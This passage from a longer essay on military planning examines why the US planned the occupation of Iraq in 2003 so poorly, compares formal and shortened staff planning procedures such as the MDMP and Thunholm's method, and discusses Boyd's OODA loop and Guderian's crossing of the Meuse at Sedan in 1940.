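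The campaign can't show whether Russian battalion commanders needed a part in the planning or just two weeks' notice. Two weeks would have been enough to find current maps, load the rifles and exchange radio keys. But giving notice only passes information down the chain of command. If the planners had consulted the commanders, they might have learned that many of the men were strangers to each other and that too many units were to use the same roads, though it's unclear whether anyone in Moscow would have listened.

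## Why was the occupation of Iraq planned so much less than the invasion?

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its officers knew the plan and had prepared for it for months, unlike most Russian officers in 2022. The Americans took Baghdad in three weeks. American officials had also studied what might follow the fall of Saddam Hussein, and several of their warnings came true. But their work had little influence on what soldiers did in April, when looters stripped the capital. RAND's *After Saddam* (2008) traces how this happened, using documents and interviews gathered up to September 2004. RAND wrote it for the US Army, and some of its authors had worked for the occupation authority.

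### 477 days and 58 days

On 27 November 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, told General Tommy Franks to plan the removal of Saddam. Franks ran Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. He started from a 1998 war plan and presented a first revision in ten days. By August 2002 he had a full campaign plan. Divisional staffs joined the work that summer, and in December Central Command tested the plan in an exercise called Internal Look.

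The plan had four phases: preparation, shaping the battlefield, decisive combat, and a "Phase IV" after the fighting. Franks told President George W. Bush in December 2001 that Phase IV would last years. Yet a year later, when a retired general at Internal Look asked what the military would do in Phase IV, nobody had a ready answer.

Bush formally gave the Defense Department responsibility for post-war Iraq on 20 January 2003. The department created the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA) under Jay Garner, a retired general who had led relief operations in northern Iraq in 1991. The war began 477 days after Rumsfeld's first order, and Garner's office existed for the last 58 of those days.

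### What people already knew

The State Department began its Future of Iraq Project in early 2002. Iraqi exiles and American officials met in 17 working groups on subjects such as justice, water and oil, and produced more than 2,000 pages in 13 volumes. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, reportedly called the result "a bunch of concept papers". He had a point, because the volumes set no priorities and assigned no tasks. The project did not produce a plan, but it could have supplied the material for one, and its members had gained useful knowledge of the problem.

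Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the Army War College came closer to a plan in *Reconstructing Iraq*, published in February 2003. They listed 135 tasks for an occupation, from policing to paying salaries, and proposed who should do each at each stage. For the first six months, they assigned 70 tasks to the military alone and 28 to the military and civilians together, which gave the military a part in 73 per cent of the tasks. They judged 35 tasks so urgent that neglecting them would put the mission at risk.

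Some planners at the ground forces' headquarters in Kuwait reached a similar view after playing out the campaign in early 2003 against a team of officers who took the enemy's side. They concluded that the campaign would defeat its own purpose. It was designed to break every means by which Saddam controlled the country, so a period without any control would follow, and they thought this was when American aims would be in most danger. They expected crime, attacks by former officials and an influx of terrorists. They wanted to plan for guarding the borders and to decide which buildings and utilities needed immediate protection.

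These planners wrote a separate plan, Eclipse II, for the period after combat. It had gone through 15 revisions by mid-March. The final draft came out on 12 April, three days after American marines helped pull down Saddam's statue in central Baghdad.

### Responsibility without means

Franks thought civilians should take charge of the aftermath. In his memoirs, he describes telling officials in Washington to attend to the day after, adding, "I'll pay attention to the day of." According to *On Point II*, an Army history of the early occupation, his staff asked who would handle the larger questions and was reportedly assured that other parts of the government would. Civilian agencies had many of the necessary skills, but none had thousands of people ready to send to Iraq, and civilians had no access to the secret war plan.

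The Defense and State departments disagreed throughout the planning. The National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, could have settled their disputes, but RAND found no sign that it had mediated between them. Its staff didn't issue guidance on the main post-war questions until late March, after the war had begun. In February, State's project leader, Tom Warrick, briefed Garner's team, and Garner hired him. Three days later, Rumsfeld told Garner to remove Warrick, saying he couldn't overturn the order because it came from too high up.

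After Internal Look, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had tried to fill the gap with a planning group called Task Force IV. It had 58 posts and a one-star general who had to persuade three- and four-star commanders. Its political adviser was an expert on China. On 21 February the group asked for decisions on ten questions, including which law would apply in Iraq, who would control the money, and what to do with the Iraqi army. It received no reply, and by the end of March the ground commander had dissolved it. About half of its staff joined Garner, but no office took charge of the group's documents.

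Garner held his own planning conference in Washington on the same day the task force submitted its questions. Several hundred officials discussed how advisers would run 23 Iraqi ministries. When someone asked who would keep order after the war, Central Command's representatives said the military would only defeat Saddam's forces and remove him, and nobody else accepted the job.

Garner thought he needed at least 300 people before leaving for Kuwait. He had 151 when he arrived on 16 March, by RAND's count, or 167 according to Musings on Iraq (2009), a blog that summarises the official reconstruction history. The military would not house them, so they worked from the Hilton, 45 minutes from the ground headquarters. Garner had planned to start in Basra, in the south, as soon as troops secured it. But about a week before the invasion he learned that most of the army would drive straight to Baghdad,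 and that he should expect to follow after 120 days.

So Garner was responsible for postwar Iraq but had no soldiers, and his plans assumed a different war from the one the army intended to fight. The staff in Kuwait knew the war plan but had no spare troops. When its planners took their worries to Lieutenant General David McKiernan, the ground commander, he left the combat plan unchanged because the Iraqi army was the most immediate threat and he did not have enough troops to both fight it and prepare for the aftermath. That was a reasonable choice for a commander with a fixed force. It was up to Franks and Rumsfeld to decide whether to use a larger force, but the staff had worked out only how to spread the available units across the country, and had never calculated how many the job required.

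### The assumptions

Planners had written down several of their assumptions but had prepared no alternatives in case one failed.

| Assumption | What planners did because of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi ministries would keep working | Prepared small teams of advisers to replace the top officials | Looters destroyed almost three-quarters of the ministries |
| Iraqi police and soldiers would help keep order | Estimated troop needs as if an effective police force existed | Most of them went home |
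| Allies would share the work | Task Force IV drew seven multinational sectors | Britain and Poland led multinational divisions, but most troops were American |
| American troops could leave quickly | Senior officials intended to keep 30,000 to 40,000 by autumn 2003 | Over 100,000 remained in autumn 2004 |
| Rebuilding would be limited | Expected to spend $2.4 billion | The programme grew to 25 times that, about $60 billion |

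The cost figures come from testimony by SIGIR, the special inspector general for Iraq reconstruction, on its 2009 history *Hard Lessons*.

Officials did prepare thoroughly for a humanitarian crisis. From the autumn of 2002 a team from several agencies worked with aid organisations on refugees, hunger and disease. Garner also feared burning oil fields, burst dams and chemical weapons. Almost none of this happened, partly because the army advanced so fast that it left the food supply largely intact. A fair assessment of the pre-war warnings includes these too. Crane and Terrill's list holds up better than most of the forecasts because it depended less on guessing which disaster would come, since an occupier has to police streets and pay salaries in almost any situation.

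### How many soldiers?

On 25 February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told senators that post-war Iraq would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, said it was hard to imagine needing more troops to keep order than to win the war. But an invader needs enough troops to beat the enemy's army, while an occupier needs enough to police the population, which may be large even if the army is weak.

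RAND compared the number of foreign soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants at the start of several occupations and peacekeeping missions. Kosovo had 20, Bosnia 18.6 and Haiti 3.5. For Iraq's 25 million people, these ratios give very different answers:

| Basis | Soldiers per 1,000 people | Soldiers for all Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 20 | 500,000 |
| Franks's maximum | 10 | 250,000 |
| RAND's figure at the outset | 6.6 | 165,000 |
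| Haiti | 3.5 | 87,500 |
| Intended for autumn 2003 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 30,000 to 40,000 |

Haiti's low figure is a reason not to treat Kosovo's as a rule, since the number of troops needed also depends on terrain, neighbours and how hard people resist. Baghdad had too few troops by any of these standards. RAND estimated that the units there could put at most 15,000 soldiers on the streets for 6.2 million people, or 2.4 per 1,000. At Kosovo's ratio, the city alone would have needed 124,000.

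Franks had assumed that troops would keep arriving after the fighting until he had met his goals. When American forces entered Baghdad, he and Rumsfeld stopped the deployment of the 1st Cavalry Division and other reinforcements. The planning staffs had no say in that decision. An officer at V Corps, the Army's main formation in Iraq, told RAND that his staff would have preferred the troops to keep coming.

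Army histories give different accounts of whether commanders had enough troops. *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (Rayburn and Sobchak, 2019) concludes that political leaders failed to provide enough, according to SOFREP's *Army Finally Releases Official History of the Iraq War*. *On Point II* reports that most senior American commanders in 2003 and 2004 thought they had enough, though they often had to concentrate troops for particular operations. Commanders may well think they have enough troops if nobody has told them that their mission includes guarding ministries.

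### Into Baghdad

In the first week of April the same army showed how well it could change a plan. Planners had expected to surround Baghdad with bases and raid the city from them. Instead, on 5 April, a tank battalion of the 3rd Infantry Division drove up a highway through the south-western suburbs to the airport, fighting most of the way, in what soldiers called a "thunder run". Two days later Colonel David Perkins led his whole brigade into the government district. His superiors had approved another raid and expected him to withdraw afterwards, but Perkins saw a chance to stay and end the battle.

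*Thunder Run* (2004), journalist David Zucchino's account of the raids, describes how nearly this failed. A missile hit the brigade's command post that morning, and the staff had to set it up again among the wreckage. A single battalion held three road junctions behind the tanks and nearly ran out of ammunition before a supply convoy fought its way through. Perkins stayed the night, and within two days Saddam's government had lost the city.

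Nobody had written a plan for holding central Baghdad with one brigade on 7 April. Perkins could improvise because everyone understood the aim, his crews had trained in the Kuwaiti desert for months, and his superiors had the authority to approve his requests and reserves to send him. He also had much better tanks than the Iraqis and could see within hours whether his gamble was working. Feedback is slower and more confusing in an occupation, so the raids don't prove that the Army would have policed Baghdad well if it had prepared. But they do make it hard to blame what came next on inflexibility among the soldiers, who had instructions for taking Baghdad but no orders to impose law and order there.

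### Six weeks in Baghdad

Looting began as the government collapsed. People carried off furniture and computers, then pulled out wiring and pipes and set buildings on fire. Garner had expected looting, but not on a scale that would leave the buildings unusable. He persuaded Franks to let him into Baghdad and arrived on 21 April. His advisers had come to supervise working ministries. Instead they walked the streets asking whether anyone knew any ministry employees, and set up temporary ministries in rooms of the palace with paper signs taped to the doors.

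Three days after Garner arrived, Rumsfeld told him that Bush would send a permanent envoy, L. Paul Bremer. Bremer reached Baghdad on 12 May to head a new Coalition Provisional Authority with the full powers of an occupier. Few of Garner's staff stayed to work for Bremer, so the Authority lost much of what the staff had learned.

Bremer's first two orders reversed guidance that Bush had endorsed in March. The National Security Council's staff had proposed removing about 25,000 members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from a public payroll of two million. No one would lose a job for party membership alone, although members would have to show why they should keep theirs. Bremer's first order, which *On Point II* dates to 16 May, dismissed everyone in the party's senior ranks, along with any full member in the top three layers of management of a ministry, hospital or university. Bremer could grant exceptions.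 The CIA's station chief reportedly warned him that the order would drive 30,000 to 50,000 people underground by nightfall.

The second order, on 23 May, dissolved the armed forces and the defence ministry. The guidance had been to keep the regular army in its barracks, use it for reconstruction, and build a new force around three to five of its divisions. The council's staff had warned against putting hundreds of thousands of soldiers out of work. Task Force IV and Feith's own office had also assumed the army would continue to exist.

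Defenders of the order are largely right that the army had already dissolved itself, since most soldiers had gone home and looters had wrecked many of their barracks. But Bremer could still have called soldiers back instead of telling them they had no army to return to. After former soldiers protested, the authority agreed in June to pay most of them a monthly stipend. It could have made the same payments to men waiting for recall.

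These orders were a different failure from the looting, which nobody had clear instructions to stop. There was an agreed policy for the army and the party, but Bremer abandoned it when he took over in May. More work on the policy in January would probably have made little difference unless it had also bound him to follow the policy, or at least to explain why he was abandoning it.

### Three replies

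Franks maintains that he did plan for Phase IV, and he did warn the president that it would be long. He also worried about "catastrophic success", a collapse of Iraqi resistance so sudden that nobody would be ready for the peace. He argued that jobs and repairs would bring security, while some of his staff thought that repairs needed security first. RAND's main criticism is that Franks often refers to Phase IV in his memoirs but never says what American forces were supposed to do in it.

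Rumsfeld told SIGIR that the government had to rely on "quickly assembled ad hoc efforts such as ORHA" because it lacked the right structure. The inspector general's office largely agreed. The first of its final lessons, as listed by ClearanceJobs, is to create one civilian and military office that plans reconstruction, carries it out and answers for the results. But Rumsfeld's department was given that work in January 2003. Bush had apparently decided on this the previous October, and officials could not explain the delay to RAND. Garner's experience also suggests that creating an office achieves little if other departments won't send it people and commanders won't show it the war plan.

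Feith gave diplomacy as a reason for planning quietly. He said his staff called their Iraq office "Special Plans" because an openly named one might have undercut talks at the United Nations. The British government made the same argument about its own preparations. Diplomacy explains some of the secrecy but not the lack of preparation, since Central Command planned an invasion during the same talks.

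Officials in Rumsfeld's department also told RAND that other agencies had blocked their best idea, which was to hand power quickly to an interim government made up mostly of exiles. They believed this would have reduced opposition to the American presence. Feith defends a quick transfer in his memoir, *War and Decision* (2008). There is little evidence that it would have worked. In July 2003 Bremer appointed a Governing Council dominated by exiles and Kurds, which RAND says was never popular with Iraqis. But that council had little power, so it was not quite the government Feith's colleagues had in mind.

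### Would better planning have changed the outcome?

Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in July 2016, called the planning and preparation for Iraq after Saddam wholly inadequate. It rejected the defence that the dangers were clear only in hindsight, because officials had identified internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. But foreseeing these dangers doesn't mean anyone could have prevented them. RAND accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened, but thinks the insurgency would have had less room to grow if troops had imposed security at once.

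The looting of the ministries looks the most preventable. Assigning a company of 120 soldiers to each of the 23 ministries Garner planned for would have taken 2,760 soldiers, or 18 per cent of those RAND thought available in Baghdad. Some would have come from units still fighting, and hospitals, banks and arms dumps would have remained open to looters. But Garner's teams would have had offices, files and a place where employees could report for work. This mainly required a list of buildings and an order, which a staff can prepare in a few weeks.

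No planning staff could have produced enough soldiers to police the whole country. Matching the ratio of soldiers to inhabitants in Kosovo would have taken 500,000, roughly the entire active strength of the US Army. But an honest estimate in 2002 would have shown Bush that he needed many more allies, a working Iraqi police force or a much more modest aim, and he could have weighed that before deciding to invade.

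## Do formal planning procedures produce better results?

The staffs that planned the invasion of Iraq wrote down assumptions without preparing for them to be wrong, although the US Army already had a standard planning procedure. Hughes (2021), in *The Military Decision-Making Process in the Multi-Domain Operating Environment*, writes that this seven-step procedure, the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP), has hardly changed since 1997. Most Western armies use a similar one. Officers study the MDMP at length, but many find they have no time to carry it out in the field.

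### Seven steps to Arden

The invented attack on Arden can show what the procedure produces. The battalion has to take the town at six in the morning, and the brigade needs its road bridge the next day. If the brigade's order arrives at two in the afternoon, the battalion has sixteen hours before the attack. A "course of action" is an outline of one way to do the job.

| Step | What the battalion staff does | What it produces |
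|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Collects maps and reports, and works out how much time it has | A timetable, and a warning order so that the companies can start loading ammunition |
| 2. Mission analysis | Works out why the brigade wants Arden; lists tasks, facts, limits and assumptions | A short mission statement and a list of assumptions to check |
| 3. Course of action development | Outlines three attacks: everyone from the west; most from the west while one company holds off the reserve at Corley; a night approach along the railway | Three sketches, each with a short description |
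| 4. Course of action analysis | Plays out each attack against an officer who acts as the enemy | Corrected versions, with timings and the decisions the commander may face |
| 5. Course of action comparison | Scores the attacks for expected losses, speed and simplicity | A recommendation |
| 6. Course of action approval | Briefs the commander, who chooses the second attack | A decision |
| 7. Orders production | Writes and checks the order | The order that the company commanders receive |

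In the second step, the staff records its assumptions that the old stone bridge south of the town is standing, that the reserve will stay at Corley until it hears firing, and that the artillery will be ready by 0545. Some of these are easy to check. For example, a patrol can look at the bridge at dusk.

In the fourth step, which soldiers call war-gaming, the staff examines what happens if an assumption fails. The officer playing the enemy blows up the stone bridge, and the staff sees that its preferred attack depends on that bridge. The staff therefore adds a branch, a prepared alternative within the operation. If the stone bridge is down, the company will block the road bridge from the near bank. The captain who finds the stone bridge destroyed at half past three then already has a second plan. The staff may also outline a sequel, an operation to follow this one, such as defending Arden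 while the brigade crosses.

Staffs often leave this step out. Harrell reports that in the US Army's division exercises, planners typically go from outlining a plan to choosing targets without playing it out, or try to do both in one meeting. He does not say how many divisions did this, or whether they fought worse than the others. He also wants the team planning the next fight to use incoming reports to confirm or discard each assumption. The Army assigns this team only five people and expects other sections to lend it more, but in the exercises they mostly don't.

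### The test of a good plan

Under the doctrine that Harrell quotes, a plan passes the test if it helps people act well when something unforeseen happens, even if events do not follow the plan. The doctrine calls the plan an "interim product". The order for Arden passes if the captain stops the reserve, even from the wrong side of the river. The Russian plan of 2022 would have failed before anyone crossed the border because it had no alternatives.

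A branch helps only if somebody foresaw the event. Otherwise, the captain depends on the stated purpose, any troops the battalion has in reserve, and knowing which assumptions lay behind his orders.

It is much easier to check whether a staff has completed seven steps than whether its plan meets this test. Even the result of the battle may not show whether the plan was good, because a good captain may have rescued a bad one. To test the plan, a staff could give the finished order to an officer who has not seen it, describe a setback that the order does not mention, and ask what he would do. Shattuck's rehearsals of unexpected events come close to this.

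### A third of the time

American staffs are supposed to use no more than a third of the time available and leave the rest to the units below them. Suppose a division has 24 hours before an attack. It takes eight and leaves sixteen. The brigade takes a third of the sixteen, and so on down. After four headquarters have each taken a third, the platoons have

24 × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 4.7 hours

| Time left when the order arrives | Division takes 8 hours | Division takes 16 hours |
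|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 16 h | 8 h |
| Battalion | 10 h 40 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Company | 7 h 7 min | 3 h 33 min |
| Platoon | 4 h 44 min | 2 h 22 min |

In the second column, only the division breaks the rule, but the platoons still lose half their time. They have to eat, sleep, look at the ground and rehearse in the time that remains, possibly in the dark. Warning orders help because lower headquarters can start work before the full order arrives, but some of that work will be wasted if the plan changes.

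Harrell thinks a well-staffed planning team can complete the MDMP in about two days. Under the one-third rule, two days of planning require six days' notice, and few enemies allow that. This helps explain why he wants a division to have one team running the current fight, another preparing the next and a third planning the one after that.

### What experienced commanders do

In the 1980s, before he collected statements of intent, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and examined more than 150 of their decisions. By the researchers' count, the commanders made about four in five without comparing options. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, thought of one response, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless he saw a flaw. Klein later found that the first move skilled chess players thought of was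 usually good.

If officers think like chess players and firefighters, the staff spends hours on two courses of action that the commander will never use. But chess players and firefighters get many attempts and quickly learn whether they were right, while a brigade commander may never fight the same kind of battle twice. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of judgement, agreed that intuition is reliable only where situations follow regular patterns and people have had a chance to learn them. Defenders of the MDMP add that slow analysis gives a commander the knowledge he will later use to decide quickly.

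*Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Rolls, 2020), a Canadian staff-college thesis, collects examples of fast decisions that worked. In Iraq in 2003, a Marine colonel used an 81-word order to tell 5,000 men with 1,000 vehicles to attack in an hour and a half. In December 1944, General George Patton's staff took 75 minutes to plan three possible attacks into the German flank in the Ardennes, each with its own code word. Patton could then start whichever one suited the outcome of his meeting with Eisenhower that morning.

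These examples are all successes, and a collection of hasty orders that failed might support a different conclusion. The successes also involved a good deal of planning. Patton's staff prepared more than one option, and an 81-word order can move 5,000 Marines only if they already know most of what they need to do.

### The Swedish comparison

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in psychology, tested a shorter procedure against the standard one. In the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021), he recalls that with the method he had learned "you never finished in time", and that he began to doubt himself. *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (Thunholm, 2000) describes the Swedish army's version, which had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. Students had to work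 out at least two courses of action for the enemy and three for their own side, each running to the end of the battle. He thought they spent too much time on alternatives and too little on understanding the situation.

In his own method, Planning Under Time-pressure, officers ask what they must accomplish, how they could do it, and how they will do it. They usually develop one course of action, simulate how it would go against the enemy, and then prepare for contingencies. The method resembles a model that Klein and John Schmitt, a retired Marine officer, published in 1999 after watching planning exercises.

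*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments comparing a short planning method with the standard one. Planners worked significantly faster with the short method, and a 2004 article Thunholm co-wrote put the gain in tempo at about 20 per cent. The two methods produced equally good plans on average in the first experiment, and the short method produced better ones in the second. Officers rated the short method 5.1 for use in realistic conditions and the standard method 2.7. Nine in ten had settled on a course of action before the procedure required them to choose, so for most of them the formal comparison could only confirm or overturn an existing choice.

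A 20 per cent gain in planning speed adds up, because each headquarters passes the time it saves to the units below. If the division, brigade and battalion in the 24-hour example all planned that much faster, the platoons would have about six hours instead of under five.

However, Thunholm was testing a procedure he had invented, and his summary gives no sample sizes. He had also noted in 2000 that there was no agreement on what makes a tactical decision good. The criteria he proposed included speed and originality, neither of which ensures that a plan will win the battle.

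He also thought a planning procedure serves as a checklist and a common method, so that any trained officer can be useful on an unfamiliar staff. His experiments mostly test whether the procedure leads to better decisions, so a staff of beginners or strangers may need the long procedure more than his results suggest. According to Wallin's *Rethinking Military Planning*, the Swedes now use the short method mainly at the lower tactical levels.

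The US Army tried Klein and Schmitt's model at Fort Leavenworth in 2003. A brigade staff of retired and serving officers trained for two days and then used it for five. They estimated that it took at least 30 per cent less time than the MDMP. When new orders forced them to change their plan drastically, they showed little of the usual reluctance to discard earlier work. They complained, however, that they tended to rush through mission analysis. They also insisted on a "premortem" in every round, an exercise in which planners imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. No second staff used the MDMP on the same problems, so the only evidence of time saved is the estimate of a staff who liked the new method.

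### Australia's two processes

Australia has gone further than the United States in building intuition into its doctrine. In November 2024 its armed forces replaced four planning processes with two. A commander working alone uses the Immediate Decision-Making Process, matching the situation to patterns known from training or experience. A staff with more time uses the Deliberate Military Appreciation Process to frame the problem, analyse the mission, and then develop and war-game at least one course of action. The staff's running estimate includes the key assumptions. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the staff must keep revising these, whereas the earlier processes contained very little that planners had to update continually.

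The commander can also tell the staff to skip steps, or turn a good sketch straight into orders. Major General Michael Krause, who wrote the doctrine, complained that the old version had "one little paragraph" allowing commanders to shorten the process, with no instructions for doing so.

Australia apparently adopted pattern matching without first trying it in its own forces, according to *The Conceptual Evolution of the Australian Army's … Planning Processes*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*. The article supports the idea but doubts that it will work unless training changes from a few long exercises to many short ones. It is also sceptical that the method will work in higher headquarters, where no single commander is an expert on land, sea and air operations. By its count, the new staff process contains 56 planning methods, the same number as the army's old one, so it will save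 time only if commanders are confident enough to leave some out.

### Solving the wrong problem

A staff can plan quickly and still misunderstand the problem. Suppose the battalion has taken Arden, and someone begins shooting at the soldiers guarding the bridge. If the mission is to stop the shooting, the staff will compare ways of patrolling the town. But if the patrols' house searches turned the townspeople against the battalion, even the best patrol plan will make things worse.

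Armies added operational design to deal with this. Planners frame the problem by describing who is involved, what each party wants and how the parties affect one another before they choose an approach. If events contradict that description, for example because shooting increases whenever patrols do, they reframe the problem and start again. American planners in 2003 had framed Iraq largely as an army to defeat, and could have used the same check in April.

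Shimon Naveh, a retired Israeli brigadier general, developed the best-known version, Systemic Operational Design, at a military research institute in the 1990s and early 2000s. Design entered American doctrine in March 2010 with the U.S. Army's *The Operations Process*. In the foreword, General Martin Dempsey called design "neither a process nor a checklist" and said it would help commanders understand complex problems before trying to solve them. He quoted a remark, supposedly by Einstein, about spending 59 minutes of an hour defining the problem and one minute solving it.

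Naveh drew on systems theory, architecture and French philosophy, and many officers could not follow him. In April 2006, Israel's chief of staff approved a doctrine influenced by his ideas. In July, Israel went to war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and its ground forces performed poorly. Matt Matthews, a US Army historian, argued in 2008 that the new doctrine's language had confused the officers who had to carry out orders based on it. But the doctrine was only three months old, so most of them had hardly had time to learn it, and the army had spent years policing the Palestinian territories instead of training for a war like this one. The war is therefore weak evidence about whether framing a problem is useful. It does suggest that an army should write its orders in words everyone already knows, and the MDMP does this fairly well.

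The US Army withdrew the 2010 manual in 2012 but kept design. In May 2022 it published a new planning manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), as Stenson (2022) reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. The manual covers both design and the MDMP. Some references date a newer edition to November 2024, though the Army does not seem to have announced it in the same way. Harrell's paper of January 2026 still treats the MDMP as the main method for division staffs. No trial of design appears to have been even as good as Thunholm's.

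### Results in battle

The studies of shorter procedures measured time, the quality of plans and officers' opinions. The Swedish dissertation *Mastering Tactics* comes closer to measuring success, because it compares tacticians' methods with their results in duels against similar opponents. Those who followed the steps of an ideal model of good practice were more likely to win. This supports having some procedure, but the model was not the MDMP, and good tacticians may simply be more likely to follow the steps.

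Real battles are unlikely to settle the question. Even if a better procedure raised a unit's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 comparable battles with each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Armies could stage that many fights only in simulators and small exercises. They would also have to assign the procedures to staffs at random, because a staff that finds time to war-game its plan is probably better to begin with.

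## Can fast adaptation replace planning?

Formal planning takes hours that an army may not have, and nobody has shown that it wins battles. An army might therefore do better to plan little and react faster than its enemy. Advocates of this approach often cite John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and US Air Force colonel. Boyd described a fight as a contest between two sides who each repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle he called the OODA loop. By orienting he meant making sense of what one sees. He thought this mattered more than speed, and that people do it with knowledge they acquired long before the fight.

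### What Boyd meant by orientation

Boyd presented his theory in slide briefings, which he rewrote constantly. Grant Hammond, who edited them as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), had seen 19 versions. The longest briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", covers the history of war, but its central idea came from air combat. American pilots in Korea had done well against the MiG-15, even though it could outclimb their F-86. Boyd attributed this partly to the F-86's wide view and hydraulic controls, which let a pilot see more and change manoeuvre sooner. He thought an army could win in a similar way, by changing the situation before the enemy had made sense of the last change.

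Boyd's stated aim in 1987 was to "enmesh adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion". *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes this line beside one from General Charles Krulak of the Marine Corps, who said he had learned from Boyd about "compressing time". Krulak's version is easier to remember, and most people know the theory in that form, as the claim that whoever completes the cycle fastest wins. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer, argues that this reading is incomplete in *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), the fullest study of Boyd's ideas.

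Two shorter briefings support Osinga. In "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd complained that the American armed forces had responded to recent failures with larger and more centralised headquarters. According to Spinuzzi's (2015) review of the briefings, Boyd wanted commanders to rely more on what people understand without being told. Osinga, in *Exploration and Refinement*, describes the briefing's subject as the implicit arrangements that let people cooperate when events move fast. Officers who have trained together and see a situation alike can act on a few words.

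Boyd's finished diagram appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", four slides from June 1995. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes orientation as the diagram's centre, shaped by genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and new information. Air University's *Errata* shows that Boyd labelled decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test". Arrows also run directly from orientation to observation and to action. A practised person can therefore act without a separate decision, much as Klein's fire commanders did, and past learning also affects where that person looks. On another slide, which Spinuzzi reproduces in *Reading :: The Essence of Winning and Losing*, Boyd wrote that without heritage, traditions and experience people lack "an implicit repertoire of psychophysical skills".

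So Boyd did not offer speed as a substitute for preparation. But preparation is broader than planning. A pilot who has flown a thousand hours is well prepared even if he has no plan for today's flight, and an army might likewise train hard and work out its campaigns as it goes.

### Nine hours at Sedan

The German crossing of the river Meuse in May 1940 is often cited as an example of speed beating deliberation. Germany invaded the Low Countries and France on 10 May. While other German armies drew the best Allied troops into Belgium, General Heinz Guderian led XIX Corps, with three armoured divisions, through the hilly Ardennes to Sedan. His memoirs, *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten* (Guderian, 1960), reprint many of the corps's orders with their times. The French times below come from Weapons and Warfare.

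| Time | Side | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:50 | German | Corps sends a preliminary order to attack across the Meuse the next day |
| 18:45 | German | 1st Panzer Division issues its order |
| 19:30 | German | 10th Panzer Division issues its preliminary order |
| 13 May, 08:15 | German | Corps issues its full order |
| 16:00 | German | Infantry starts to cross |
| 19:00 | French | General Lafontaine of the 55th Division receives two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counter-attack |
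| 14 May, about 04:00 | French | Lafontaine orders the counter-attack |

Two German divisions issued orders within an hour and forty minutes of hearing from the corps, while Lafontaine took nine hours to order an attack with troops he had been given for it. But the corps itself took more than fourteen hours to follow its first order with a full one. Guderian's divisions could use those hours to bring up guns and boats because they already knew roughly what the full order would contain.

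Lafontaine's delay gave the Germans time to get tanks across the river near Sedan. On the evening of the 13th they had only infantry across, and their engineers were still building a bridge for the tanks. By the time the French attacked the next morning, German tanks were there to meet them. Guderian reports that the French lost about 70 tanks. A faster order might not have saved the situation, though, since Lafontaine also had faulty communications and his tanks could move only slowly along roads full of retreating soldiers.

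French officers had also misunderstood what kind of battle they were in. Lafontaine had learned to seal off a breakthrough with carefully prepared infantry and artillery. In the First World War there had usually been time for this, because attackers tired and outran their supplies, and French commanders expected the same again (Weapons and Warfare, *The Sedan sector in detail*). As late as 7 May, General Huntziger, whose army held the sector, did not believe the Germans would attack at Sedan (Weapons and Warfare, *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*). This fits Boyd's full theory better than the short one, because Lafontaine would still have been preparing for the wrong kind of battle if he had gone through his usual steps twice as fast.

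### Orders from the files

Guderian credits the speed to orders prepared in advance. On 12 May his superior, General Ewald von Kleist, told him to attack at four the next afternoon. With so little time, Guderian writes, his staff took the orders they had written for a map exercise in Koblenz, changed the date and times, and issued them. The exercise had set the attack for ten in the morning, but the orders otherwise fitted. He says the 1st and 10th Panzer Divisions did the same.

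The orders he reprinted mostly support this. At 18:45 the 1st Panzer Division put into force an attack order it had already prepared, and no staff could have written a full divisional attack order in the 55 minutes since the corps's message. But the divisional staff changed more than the times. It moved the assembly area forward to the river and warned that some of the expected artillery and engineers would not arrive. The corps also lent the division heavy guns from its two neighbours. Guderian does not print the exercise orders beside the real ones, so readers can't compare them line by line. He also leaves the date of the exercise blank in his notes, and it may have been held after the Koblenz war game of 7 February that he describes elsewhere.

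At that war game Guderian had proposed attacking across the Meuse on the fifth day of the campaign. Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, called the idea senseless and wanted to wait for the infantry and attack on the ninth or tenth day. The corps actually attacked on the fourth day. General Erich von Manstein had first proposed the advance through the Ardennes, and Mungo Melvin, one of his biographers, describes months of bitter argument over the campaign plan. Guderian also knew the ground, because he had attended a staff officers' course in Sedan early in 1918. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* says German tanks had radios because Guderian had insisted on them years earlier.

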